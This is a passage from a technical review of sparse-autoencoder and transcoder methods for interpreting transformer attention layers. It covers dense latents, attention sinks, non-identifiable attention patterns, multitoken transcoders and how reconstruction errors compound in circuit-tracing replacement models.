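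The results don't show which attention layers write dense signals, or how many they write. A signal written at layer 3 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so it can produce a dense latent at layer 12 without being in layer 12's attention output. A signal can also be a large part of one attention output but too small a part of the residual stream to get a latent there. Attention outputs vary in fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so a few dense directions could account for much of their variance.

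One could easily check this by counting how often each latent in the existing attention SAEs activates. The frequency distributions that Lieberum et al. and McDougall et al. discuss are for residual-stream SAEs.

### Penalising frequent latents

Some researchers try to get rid of dense latents instead. Smith and colleagues added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. Up to constants, the new penalty is

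$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent that is active on 1% of tokens costs $1.1\lambda$ per activation, and one that is active on half of them costs $6\lambda$. In the earlier example, where $\lambda$ was worth 0.5% of the variance, the second latent would have to remove more than 3% of the variance each time.

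The SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most dense latents and hardly changed the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty at the same sparsity, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues used a similar penalty for Gemma 3. With an aggressive version, no latent in their residual-stream SAEs was active on more than 10% of tokens. The Gemma 2 SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues, trained without the penalty, had a cluster of extremely frequent latents at every dictionary size from 16,000 to 524,000.

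The main argument for the penalty is that frequent latents are harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues had a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict which texts activate it. For Gemma 3 1B, the scores were slightly lower for frequent latents. Smith and colleagues note that averages of such scores usually weight every latent equally, which can hide the problem. An SAE could reconstruct the whole vector with a few dense, meaningless latents, use all the others for specific word pairs, and still get an excellent average score. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by its frequency, the SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs.

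However, a latent with a low score may still be meaningful. A context-binding latent would score low whatever its function, because no single explanation covers the different texts in which it activates. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues automatically generated explanations of such a latent, the explanations were specific when all the examples came from one text and vague when they came from several.

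If the dense latents are forbidden, their signal has to go somewhere else. There are at least four possibilities:

- Several rarer latents divide it up. If two opposed latents together cover every token, a limit of 10% means that at least ten latents have to replace them, for example one for late positions in code and another for late positions in dialogue.
- Latents that are active anyway absorb it. Each could include a small component along the dense direction, at no extra cost in active latents.
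- The decoder's bias takes over the part that is the same on every token.
- The rest goes into the error.

The small loss in reconstruction quality suggests that most of the signal survives in one of the first three forms. Smith and colleagues worry about the first, which they compare to sweeping the problem under the rug. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that frequent latents might be the axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would move the SAE further from the model's own features. A co-author replied that this was quite plausible.

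But a small change in total error can include a large change in one signal. If a dense subspace holds 3% of the variance and the penalty pushes a third of it into the error, the FVU rises by only 0.01. A direct test would train one SAE with the penalty and one without, and compare their errors within the dense subspace. None of these studies reports this comparison. The evidence so far partly supports both sides, since the dense signals are real but SAEs often learn latents that describe them poorly.

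### Attention to the first token

One dense signal is specific to attention. Because a head's weights must sum to one, many heads put most of their weight on the first token when no other token is relevant. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced this to a few enormous values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four values in a layer's output reach as much as 10,000 times the median. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they hardly depend on the text. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's predictions, but setting them to their average values had almost no effect. They therefore act as constants that the model stores at tokens with little meaning.

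*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how these values attract attention. After normalisation, a vector with a few huge coordinates is nearly the same in every text, so its key is nearly constant too. Some heads produce queries that align with this key, so they attend to the first token by default.

The value vector is nearly constant for the same reason, and exactly constant if every text starts with the same opening marker, because the marker can attend only to itself. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) therefore describes the sink as an implicit bias in the attention output. It cites an experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues in which a GPT-2 model trained with explicit bias terms in its attention layers developed neither the huge values nor the sink.

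An SAE's own bias can supply such a constant, but how well it absorbs the sink depends on what else the head does. Write $v_1$ for the first token's value vector. Since the weights sum to one, a head's output is

$$z_t^h = v_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{t} a_{t,i}^h\,(v_i - v_1)$$

If a head attends to the first token most of the time, the SAE's bias can equal $v_1$. Relative to this bias, the signal isn't dense, because the SAE needs latents for this head only when it attends to another token. The latent for copying "board" would then have the direction $v_{\text{board}} - v_1$.

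The bias works less well when a head's weight on the first token varies. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight there on half of the tokens and 0.5 on the other half, and spreads the rest so thinly that it contributes almost nothing. If $v_1$ has length 1, the bias can supply the average, $0.7\,v_1$. This leaves $+0.2\,v_1$ on some tokens and $-0.2\,v_1$ on others, with a squared length of 0.04. If $\lambda$ is a little above 0.04, the SAE drops this part, and the reconstruction contains the same amount of $v_1$ on every token. The information about how much weight the head put on the first token is then in the error.

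In the residual stream, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions align with the decoder's bias. This is some indirect evidence that the bias supplies an average and the latents adjust it. They also speculated that some nullspace latents track the attention sink, but did not test this. Neither point shows what happens in an attention SAE, but one could measure that by comparing each head's slice of the bias with $v_1$.

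Newer models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink, an extra attention target that isn't a token. In some heads, the learnable sink took over much of the unused attention weight, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left the learnable sink out of the final design.

Standard evaluations reveal little about any of this. Lieberum and colleagues excluded special tokens, such as the opening marker, from both training and evaluation, and McDougall and colleagues masked them when computing their results. This makes sense for the marker's own vector, which is the same in every text and can be extremely large. Lieberum and colleagues dropped the fixed text before each user's message for the same reasons when they trained SAEs on an instruction-tuned model.

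Even when the marker is left out, other tokens' attention outputs still contain $v_1$, and the SAE has to rebuild it. FVU excludes the constant part of $v_1$ and measures only changes in its amount. Loss recovered includes the constant part, because setting the output to zero removes $v_1$ and the SAE's bias alone can put much of it back. An SAE trained without the marker may also rebuild the marker's own output badly, and the reported scores wouldn't show it. When such an SAE is inserted into a running model, the original vector should stay in place at the marker's position, since so many heads attend to it.

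## Which tokens were attended to, and by which heads

When an SAE misses how much weight a head put on the first token, it loses information that was in the attention output, and a better SAE could recover it. But much of the attention pattern never reaches the output. A head passes on only an average of value vectors, so even an SAE with no reconstruction error doesn't record which tokens went into that average.

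### Different patterns, identical outputs

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If it splits its attention evenly between the first two, its pattern is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its output is 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). If it attends only to the third token, its pattern is (0, 0, 1) and its output is again (0.5, 0.5). An SAE trained on attention outputs receives the same vector in both cases, so it has to activate the same latents at the same strengths, whatever its dictionary size or sparsity penalty.

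The problem also arises when no weight is exactly zero, as is always the case with a softmax. For example, the patterns (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) both give (0.5, 0.5).

The later layers also receive only the output of this head, so they aren't affected by which of the two patterns produced it. Delta loss and FVU therefore can't detect the gap, which matters only for tracing where the information came from.

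The example relies on a coincidence, because the third value lies exactly halfway between the other two. If the three values formed a triangle, one could work out the pattern from the output and the values. In longer texts, no coincidence is necessary. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that when a text has more tokens than the head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. The argument is mostly counting. A pattern over $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. The output of a head with $d$ dimensions fixes at most $d$ combinations of them, and the rule that the weights sum to one fixes one more. This leaves at least

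$$n - d - 1$$

independent directions in which the pattern can change without changing the output. For a head with 64 dimensions at the end of a 1,024-token text, that is 959 directions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions produces another valid pattern.

How large the step can be depends on the attention pattern. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero and can barely decrease, so an alternative pattern has to take weight from the main token and approximate its value with a mixture of the other tokens' values. It is therefore usually easier to tell from the output what a head attended to when it copies a single token than when it attends broadly. But in the first layer of a rotary model, two occurrences of the same word have identical value vectors, so the output is the same whichever one the head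 attended to.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative pattern counts only if the head's own query and key computation could produce it. This can rule out some alternatives. However, both definitions assume that the analyst knows all the value vectors, which an SAE on attention outputs doesn't receive.

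Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output, and called the rest effective attention. In the three-token example, both patterns have the same effective attention, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which matches neither of them. In BERT, an early language model with 64-dimensional heads, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the marker that separates sentences, and this peak disappeared in effective attention. Effective weights can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) avoids this with a projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution. These methods are useful for identifying the attention that affected the output, but they don't recover the head's actual pattern.

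### Attribution with the recorded pattern

The simplest way to recover the source tokens is to save the attention pattern while running the model. Kissane and colleagues call their version of this direct feature attribution. It uses the sum from the first section, which has one term $a_{t,j}^h\, w_{i,h}\cdot W_V^h x_j$ for each head $h$ and source token $j$. Adding up the terms for one head or one source token gives its contribution. Only the token contributions require the saved pattern, because each head has its own block of coordinates in $z$.

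In the three-token example, a latent with encoder direction (1, 1) has an activation of 1 under both patterns. The first two tokens each contribute 0.5 under (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the third token contributes the full 1 under (0, 0, 1). The attributions differ because the recorded pattern is a separate input to the formula.

Knowing which head was involved only partly indicates what it was doing. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. For example, one head in layer 10 both copies digits and completes web addresses. Removing this head raised the loss on the test set for each task more than removing any other head in the layer.

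In other cases, the head is the crucial part of the explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They used residual-stream SAEs and measured how much each head contributes to the connection between a latent $s$ at an earlier token $j$ and a latent $r$ at token $t$:

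$$f_s\, f_r\,\left(d_r\cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) a_{t,j}^h$$

Latents on "banana" fed into a latent for plausible properties of things when the question contained "yellow", and into one for discordant statements when it contained "red". The source latents differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results. The explanation was that a different set of heads carried the information in each prompt. Scaling the output of even one of these heads could flip the model's answer. A method that adds up the heads' contributions before reporting them would not show which heads carried the information.

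Neither form of attribution explains why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Their earlier method, which treated the attention pattern as given, showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally", but not why it attended to that token rather than another. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the trace leads from the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B" but omits how the model chose B.

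The texts that activate a latent can still provide a clue. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and they look redundant. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the latents associated with the first head mostly activated when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. In tests on random repeated sequences, the first head put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token to be copied when only one token matched, and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. The second head put 0.7 there even with a single match. They then shortened longer matches in real text to one token by replacing the other matching token. The first head's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43. The output SAE led them to the right hypothesis, but they needed the attention patterns to test it.

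### Multitoken transcoders

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists three shortcomings of attention output SAEs. The latents don't explain how attention patterns form. They show activity only at the token that receives the information. The heads that contribute to a latent also vary from prompt to prompt. The report, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, also describes an alternative, the multitoken transcoder, that fixes the last two problems.

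A multitoken transcoder predicts an attention layer's output from the residual stream entering the layer at every position. It first applies an SAE-like encoder to each source token $j$ separately, computing an activation $g_i(x_j)$ for each latent $i$.

Next, the transcoder moves these activations to later tokens. Each latent has a learned list of weights $c_{i,h}$, one per head, called its head loading vector. The transcoder uses them to mix the heads' recorded patterns into a single pattern for that latent:

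$$u_i(t) = \sum_{j\le t}\Big(\sum_h c_{i,h}\, a_{t,j}^h\Big)\, g_i(x_j)$$

The mix also includes an extra pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so a latent can represent purely local computation.

Finally, a decoder at the receiving token multiplies each moved activation by the latent's output direction and adds up the results:

$$\hat{o}_t = \sum_i u_i(t)\, d_i + b$$

Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, with an L1 penalty on the source activations and a second penalty that prevents dead latents.

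Suppose such a transcoder has one latent for each token in the three-token example. Under the first pattern, two latents each deliver 0.5 to the receiving token. Under the second, the third latent delivers 1. The predicted output is the same, but different latents produce it, because the encoder reads the tokens before the head averages them. The transcoder still depends on the recorded patterns, so it can't explain them either.

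Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model. One latent attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first break in repetitive code. A common type of latent combined positive weight on the current token with negative weight on the previous one. No single head can have this pattern, because softmax weights are positive. The researchers don't know what these latents are for, but suggest they may detect changes between neighbouring tokens.

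### Features spread over several heads

A model can avoid some mistakes by combining heads. As the "keep … in mind" example from the first section showed, a head that attends to "keep" promotes the same words whichever token it attends from. Suppose one head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and promotes "mind". A second head attends to "keep" only from "at", where it suppresses "mind" and promotes "bay". The sum of their outputs predicts the right word in both cases, and the pattern for "keep in mind" is the first head's pattern minus the second's.

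To test how common such combinations are, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the transcoder in which each latent can use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active latents. Its latents also looked worse on inspection and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers say these results moved them moderately towards the view that models spread features over heads.

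I think "moderate" is right, because simple redundancy could produce a similar increase in L0. Suppose two heads attend to "Sally" with somewhat different patterns and copy it into the same direction. The ordinary transcoder can represent both with one latent, but the single-head version needs two, and both are active on "Sally". L0 doubles even though each head's behavior is simple and understandable on its own.

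*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* gives each head its own encoder, deliberately restricting each latent to one head to prevent the heads from becoming entangled during training. Every latent then has a known head, but a feature that several heads carry would need several latents.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace an attention layer with thousands of narrow heads, using a method called Lorsa. Each narrow head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active on each token. To estimate how widely each narrow head's output is spread across the ordinary heads, they counted how many ordinary heads it takes to account for 90% of that output in Pythia-160M, which has 12 ordinary heads per layer.

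| Ordinary heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

These shares describe the units Lorsa learned, which may not match the model's own. One narrow Lorsa head that copies "you" by induction drew almost equally on two ordinary heads in layer 5. Each of those two heads performs induction on its own, so this looks more like redundancy than a feature spread across heads.

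In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence from a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are necessary on any input. In the attention layer they examined, every query and key piece had weights in more than one head. They note that this alone is weak evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there. But one query piece interacted strongly with one key piece at short distances in several heads. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

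The heads involved seemed to read mostly different parts of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may use several heads because one head can't carry enough information about the previous token. If so, a feature in one head's output would be only part of what this mechanism moves.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that models spread some features over several heads, but in *HeadVis*, a later report from Anthropic, they write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token mechanism doesn't meet this standard, because one head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and is easy to recognise without the others. So there is good evidence that heads share work, but much less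 evidence that some features can't be found by studying heads one at a time.

Luger and colleagues also point out that a head can do several jobs without any such hiding. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and connects each line break to an earlier one. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write these results in different directions that later layers can distinguish. An output SAE could in principle separate the three jobs for the same reason.

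### Features spread over layers

Jermyn and colleagues tested the spread across layers by training SAEs on value vectors, concatenated across heads before the attention pattern averages them. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model, the two layers with the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on each layer's values and a third on both layers' values together. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active latents as the two separate SAEs combined.

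This shows that the two layers' values contain much of the same information, which they regard as significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. If both sets of values carried exactly the same properties, a joint SAE would need one latent wherever the separate SAEs need two, and L0 would fall by exactly half. But the layers could share properties just because both read from a residual stream that persists from layer 4 to layer 10, even if their heads attend to different tokens and use what they copy for different purposes. An SAE on values can't show whether the heads differ in these ways, because it doesn't receive the attention patterns.

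The researchers also found that a cross-layer variant of attention output SAEs, combined with transcoders for the MLP layers, reconstructed somewhat better at a given L0 than separate SAEs. This result is more relevant to the question because it concerns outputs, but they give no figures for the improvement.

### Whether "where" and "what" belong together

An SAE trained on attention outputs learns what information was moved, but the tokens and heads it came from have to be calculated afterwards. This works well if the information is independent of the route it takes. If a model always moves certain information along certain routes, a method that learns the information and routes together should find better units.

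In the first of two comparisons between a multitoken transcoder and an ordinary SAE, Jermyn and colleagues took the SAE's latents and moved each one through whichever head carried it most in the given text. The transcoder's latents looked only slightly cleaner. The comparison was uneven because the transcoder could combine heads and the SAE could switch heads from text to text.

The second comparison was more controlled. The researchers trained one encoder while alternating between two decoders. One reconstructed the encoder's input, as in an SAE, and the other was a single-head transcoder's decoder. Only the SAE steps updated the encoder. Compared with an ordinary single-head transcoder, this version did somewhat better when very few latents were active and the error was high. Elsewhere it was comparable or substantially worse, and its latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers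 conclude that "where" and "what" are probably coupled.

A related test comes from Lorsa, which normally learns its own query and key weights. When He et al. fixed these to the model's original weights, FVU rose from about 11.2% to 12.4%. The increase is consistent with coupling, but it is small.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one key piece in their model is active mainly on punctuation, line breaks and other text boundaries, and that the value pieces that tend to be active with it also respond to such tokens. However, keys and values at a given position come from the same residual stream vector, so a key piece and a value piece that both respond to commas will always be active together, even if the model never uses one to control the other.

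However, at least for copying, a head can perform the same step under many different rules for where to attend, and an output SAE cannot represent which rule applied. Luger and colleagues studied a head that matches rhymes. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies that line break into the prediction. The matching rule differs from ordinary induction, but the copying step is identical. In the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, the copying step also stays the same across many kinds of text, while what makes the head attend varies.

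### How many directions a feature moves

A head that completes a fixed phrase such as "keep in mind" needs to move only one direction from the attended token to the output, whereas an induction head has to move many because it can copy almost any word. If attention features came in these two types, one would expect many small groups of latents and a few large ones.

Each latent of a multitoken transcoder moves one direction, so a feature that moves many directions should appear as a group of latents with nearly the same head loadings. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the latents by these loadings and varied the number of groups over many orders of magnitude. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small groups, progressively fewer large ones and no gap that would suggest two distinct types. The two-layer value SAE showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that attention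 features may form a continuum, from those that copy large parts of the residual stream to those that copy very little.

A group of latents may contain several features, though. The head that handles years, long words and line breaks could produce three sets of latents with the same head loadings, and this method would count them as one group. Group size is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many directions one feature moves.

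This also affects output SAEs, because each of their latents has only one direction. The hundreds of latents for copying particular tokens in the two-layer model may all be pieces of one induction feature. Luger and colleagues note that attention output SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa all split such features, which might be easier to understand whole. So very large dictionaries may be needed partly because each latent is limited to one direction, and the model's computation may be simpler than the number of latents suggests.

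### What output SAEs still offer

Attention output SAEs are easier to train than multitoken transcoders because they can be trained on one token position at a time, while the transcoders need whole texts. Their latents are also usually interpretable. Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 active latents from each layer of GPT-2 Small and judged 80% of them interpretable, with layers ranging from 60% to 97%. He and colleagues ran 24 automated comparisons between Lorsa heads and SAE latents on Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in six, the SAEs scored higher in three, and the other 15 were ties. At equal size and sparsity, the SAEs had lower reconstruction loss in the layer tested, as expected, since an SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct.

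Output SAEs have also answered questions that studies of whole heads left open. In the sentences about John and Mary, earlier work had shown that induction heads write a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal represents. Kissane and colleagues found three latents in layer 5 suggesting that it represents whether the name first appeared before or after "and". They tested this without the SAE by replacing the layer 5 and 6 attention outputs at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the names and their distances but keeping their order around "and" preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

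Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multitoken transcoders to output SAEs because the transcoders show more. Adding output SAEs to their circuit diagrams made the diagrams easier to interpret, but less so than they had hoped, since the new latents often showed what one could have guessed anyway. Neither method explains the attention patterns, so they also explore QK diagonalisation in the same report, which tries to rebuild the patterns from paired query and key features. Kamath and colleagues later chose residual-stream SAEs over multitoken transcoders and output SAEs, partly because those two methods accumulated more error across layers.

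Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes Lorsa publicly available through circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, in which each attention node is a Lorsa head. Users can see which earlier tokens contributed to each node and which pairs of query and key features contributed most to its attention.

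## Tracing errors with attention patterns held fixed

An error in one layer's attention output spreads because later heads copy from a residual stream that contains it. Its effect on later tokens is hard to calculate in the full model, since the error can also change where those heads attend. Analysts therefore usually record the attention patterns on a prompt and treat them as constants.

### Why frozen patterns make influence additive

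Freezing the patterns removes one nonlinear step, the softmax, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. Most models also normalise each layer's input from the residual stream, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. This makes the effect of one part of the stream depend on the rest, so analysts freeze the divisor too. With both frozen, an attention layer is a linear map, so doubling an input doubles its effect, and the combined effect of two inputs is the sum of their separate effects.

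Kissane and colleagues used this to trace a latent in one attention SAE back to latents in earlier attention layers, and to trace those back in turn. Their method cannot trace through MLP layers, because those layers are nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, so that the input to each latent's activation function is an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and reconstruction errors.

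### How an error travels through later heads

Write $\delta_j$ for the part of the residual stream at position $j$ that a reconstruction misses. For an SAE on $z$, this is $W_O\,\varepsilon_j$. After one more attention layer with frozen patterns, the missing part at position $t$ is

$$\delta'_t = \delta_t + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le t} a_{t,j}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h\, \delta_j$$

The first term is the error that was already at position $t$. The second is what the heads copy there from other positions and from $t$ itself. (The frozen divisors only rescale the matrices.)

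If $A_1$ stands for everything that the heads of the first later layer do to the error, and $A_2$ for the heads of the second, the result after two layers is

$$\delta'' = (I + A_2)(I + A_1)\,\delta = \delta + A_1\delta + A_2\delta + A_2 A_1\delta$$

The last term is a sum over pairs of heads, in which head $h$ moves the error from $j$ to $k$ and head $h'$ moves it on to $t$:

$$(A_2A_1\delta)_t = \sum_{h,h'}\ \sum_{j\le k\le t} a_{t,k}^{h'}\,a_{k,j}^{h}\; W_O^{h'}W_V^{h'}\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,\delta_j$$

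Suppose a text has two tokens, and the reconstruction has an error of size 1 at the first and none at the second. Each later layer has one head, whose OV circuit multiplies its input by 0.4. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second splits its attention evenly between the two. After one layer, the second token has an error of 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. After two layers, its error is 0.52. The routes through only one of the heads contribute 0.2 each, and the routes through both contribute 0.12.

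How much error a head passes on depends on where it attends. A head that averages evenly over 100 tokens, each with an unrelated error of size 0.1, passes on an error of 0.01. If all the errors point the same way, it passes on the full 0.1. A head that attends mostly to one token passes on most of that token's error, subject to its OV circuit.

### Whether errors from different layers add up

Every layer that an analyst replaces contributes an error of its own. Suppose 25 layers each add an error of length 0.1, which reaches the last layer unchanged. If the errors are unrelated, their squared lengths add up, and the total has length $\sqrt{25}\cdot 0.1 = 0.5$. If they all point in the same direction, the lengths themselves add up, to 2.5. For errors of length $s$ from $n$ layers, with an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ between pairs, the total is

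$$\Big\lVert \sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\delta_\ell \Big\rVert = s\,\sqrt{n\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,\rho\big)}$$

Even a little alignment matters. With $\rho = 0.1$, the total is 0.92, nearly twice the unrelated case.

The relative size of the error depends on the length of the stream. If each layer's output has length 1 and the outputs are also unrelated, the stream has length 5. An error of 0.5 is then 10% of the stream's length, the same share as in each single layer, while an error of 2.5 is half of it. So the relative error grows if the errors are more aligned with one another than the outputs are, or if later layers amplify the errors. Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from GPT-2, OPT and Pythia that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth, so an early error becomes a smaller share of the stream unless later layers amplify it.

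Errors from different layers may partly align. If heads in several layers copy the same rare surname in a similar direction, and none of the layers' dictionaries has a latent for it, the errors will point in a similar direction too. The same could happen with a dense signal that every SAE drops. Errors caused by interference between unrelated latents are less likely to align.

Nobody seems to have measured the cosine similarity between attention SAE errors in different layers. Engels and colleagues tried to predict a later SAE's error from the outputs of earlier SAEs rather than from the earlier SAEs' errors, so their results provide little evidence about whether errors in different layers point in similar directions.

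The best indirect evidence comes from MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for the four MLPs of their 67-million-parameter model to match the model's output probabilities. They varied the training method and tested the transcoders under different conditions. "Clean" inputs come from the original model, and "distorted" inputs include the errors of transcoders in earlier layers.

| Training | Test | Rise in loss |
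|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | One layer replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One layer at a time | All four replaced | 0.56–0.99 |
| All four, clean inputs | Clean inputs | 0.18 at best |
| All four, clean inputs | Distorted inputs | About 2.9–3.5 |
| All four, distorted inputs | Distorted inputs | 0.32 at best |
| All four, distorted inputs | Clean inputs | About 1.6–2.2 |

The first two rows allow a rough estimate of how closely the errors align. For small errors, the loss rises approximately with the square of the error's length. Four unrelated errors should raise the loss about four times as much as one error does, or by 0.52 to 0.76. Four fully aligned errors should raise it about sixteen times as much, or by 2.1 to 3.0. The measured range is much closer to the estimate for unrelated errors, though slightly higher. The estimate is crude because the errors are not small and the model has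 only four layers.

The other rows show a second problem, which adding up fixed vectors does not capture: a transcoder can make errors on a distorted input that it would not make on a clean one. The transcoders trained on clean inputs did well on them but very badly on distorted ones. Those trained on distorted inputs did badly when the distortion was absent, so they had learned to compensate for errors in earlier layers as well as to imitate their own MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, which splits the weights into pieces, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test condition.

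Attention replacements can have sizeable errors too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which replaces both the attention and the MLP layers of a chess model, reports errors of up to about 0.3 times the length of the original output. It also finds that the attention replacements explain less of the variance in the middle layers. These are errors of single layers, so they don't show how much the errors align.

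### Replacement models and error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues built two kinds of replacement model from the same transcoders, and errors build up in only one of them. They worked with an 18-layer research model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement models keep the original attention layers.

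In the first kind, the transcoders replace every MLP and the model runs without correction. Each layer receives the errors of earlier layers, and the heads recompute their attention patterns from the distorted stream. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

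Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar result for GPT-2 Small. The best transcoder had about 590,000 latents across 12 layers, with an average of 79 active per token, and reached a token accuracy of 59%.

The second kind is the local replacement model, which applies to a single prompt. The analyst runs the original model on the prompt, records what the transcoders miss at every layer and position, and adds these errors back as constants. The analyst also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. The result matches the original model exactly, however bad the transcoders are. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

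The quality of the transcoders shows up instead in the attribution graph, a diagram of how latents, tokens and errors influence one another and the output. Each error term becomes an error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs, so an analyst can't trace an influence back past it. On one prompt, a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

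Two scores measure how often this happens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens without meeting an error node.

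For one prompt on the 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement.

The length of the paths can explain this gap. If 80% of the influence survives each step, then $0.8^n$ survives $n$ steps. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. At per-step survival rates of 0.80 and 0.78, these lengths would give replacement scores of $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual scores. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but it illustrates how a modest error at each step can hide most of the influence along a long path.

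### When the error terms stay constant

The local replacement model is exact only while nothing changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 10, its transcoder predicts 8, and the error term supplies the missing 2. If an experiment halves the input and the MLP's output falls to 5, the transcoder may predict 4. The error term still adds 2, so the local replacement model gives 6 instead of 5.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same change in both models, with attention patterns frozen in both, and comparing how later activations responded. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The size of the response was much less accurate than its direction, and the researchers suspect the normalisation step is the cause. In the original model, the divisor grows when a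 change makes the stream larger, which dampens the change, whereas a frozen divisor stays the same.

The graphs are more reliable over a few layers. When Ameisen and colleagues deleted latents on 20 prompts, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody carries a bound on the transcoders' approximation error through to the attributions, so the graph's edges come without error estimates.

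### Head paths and checkpointing

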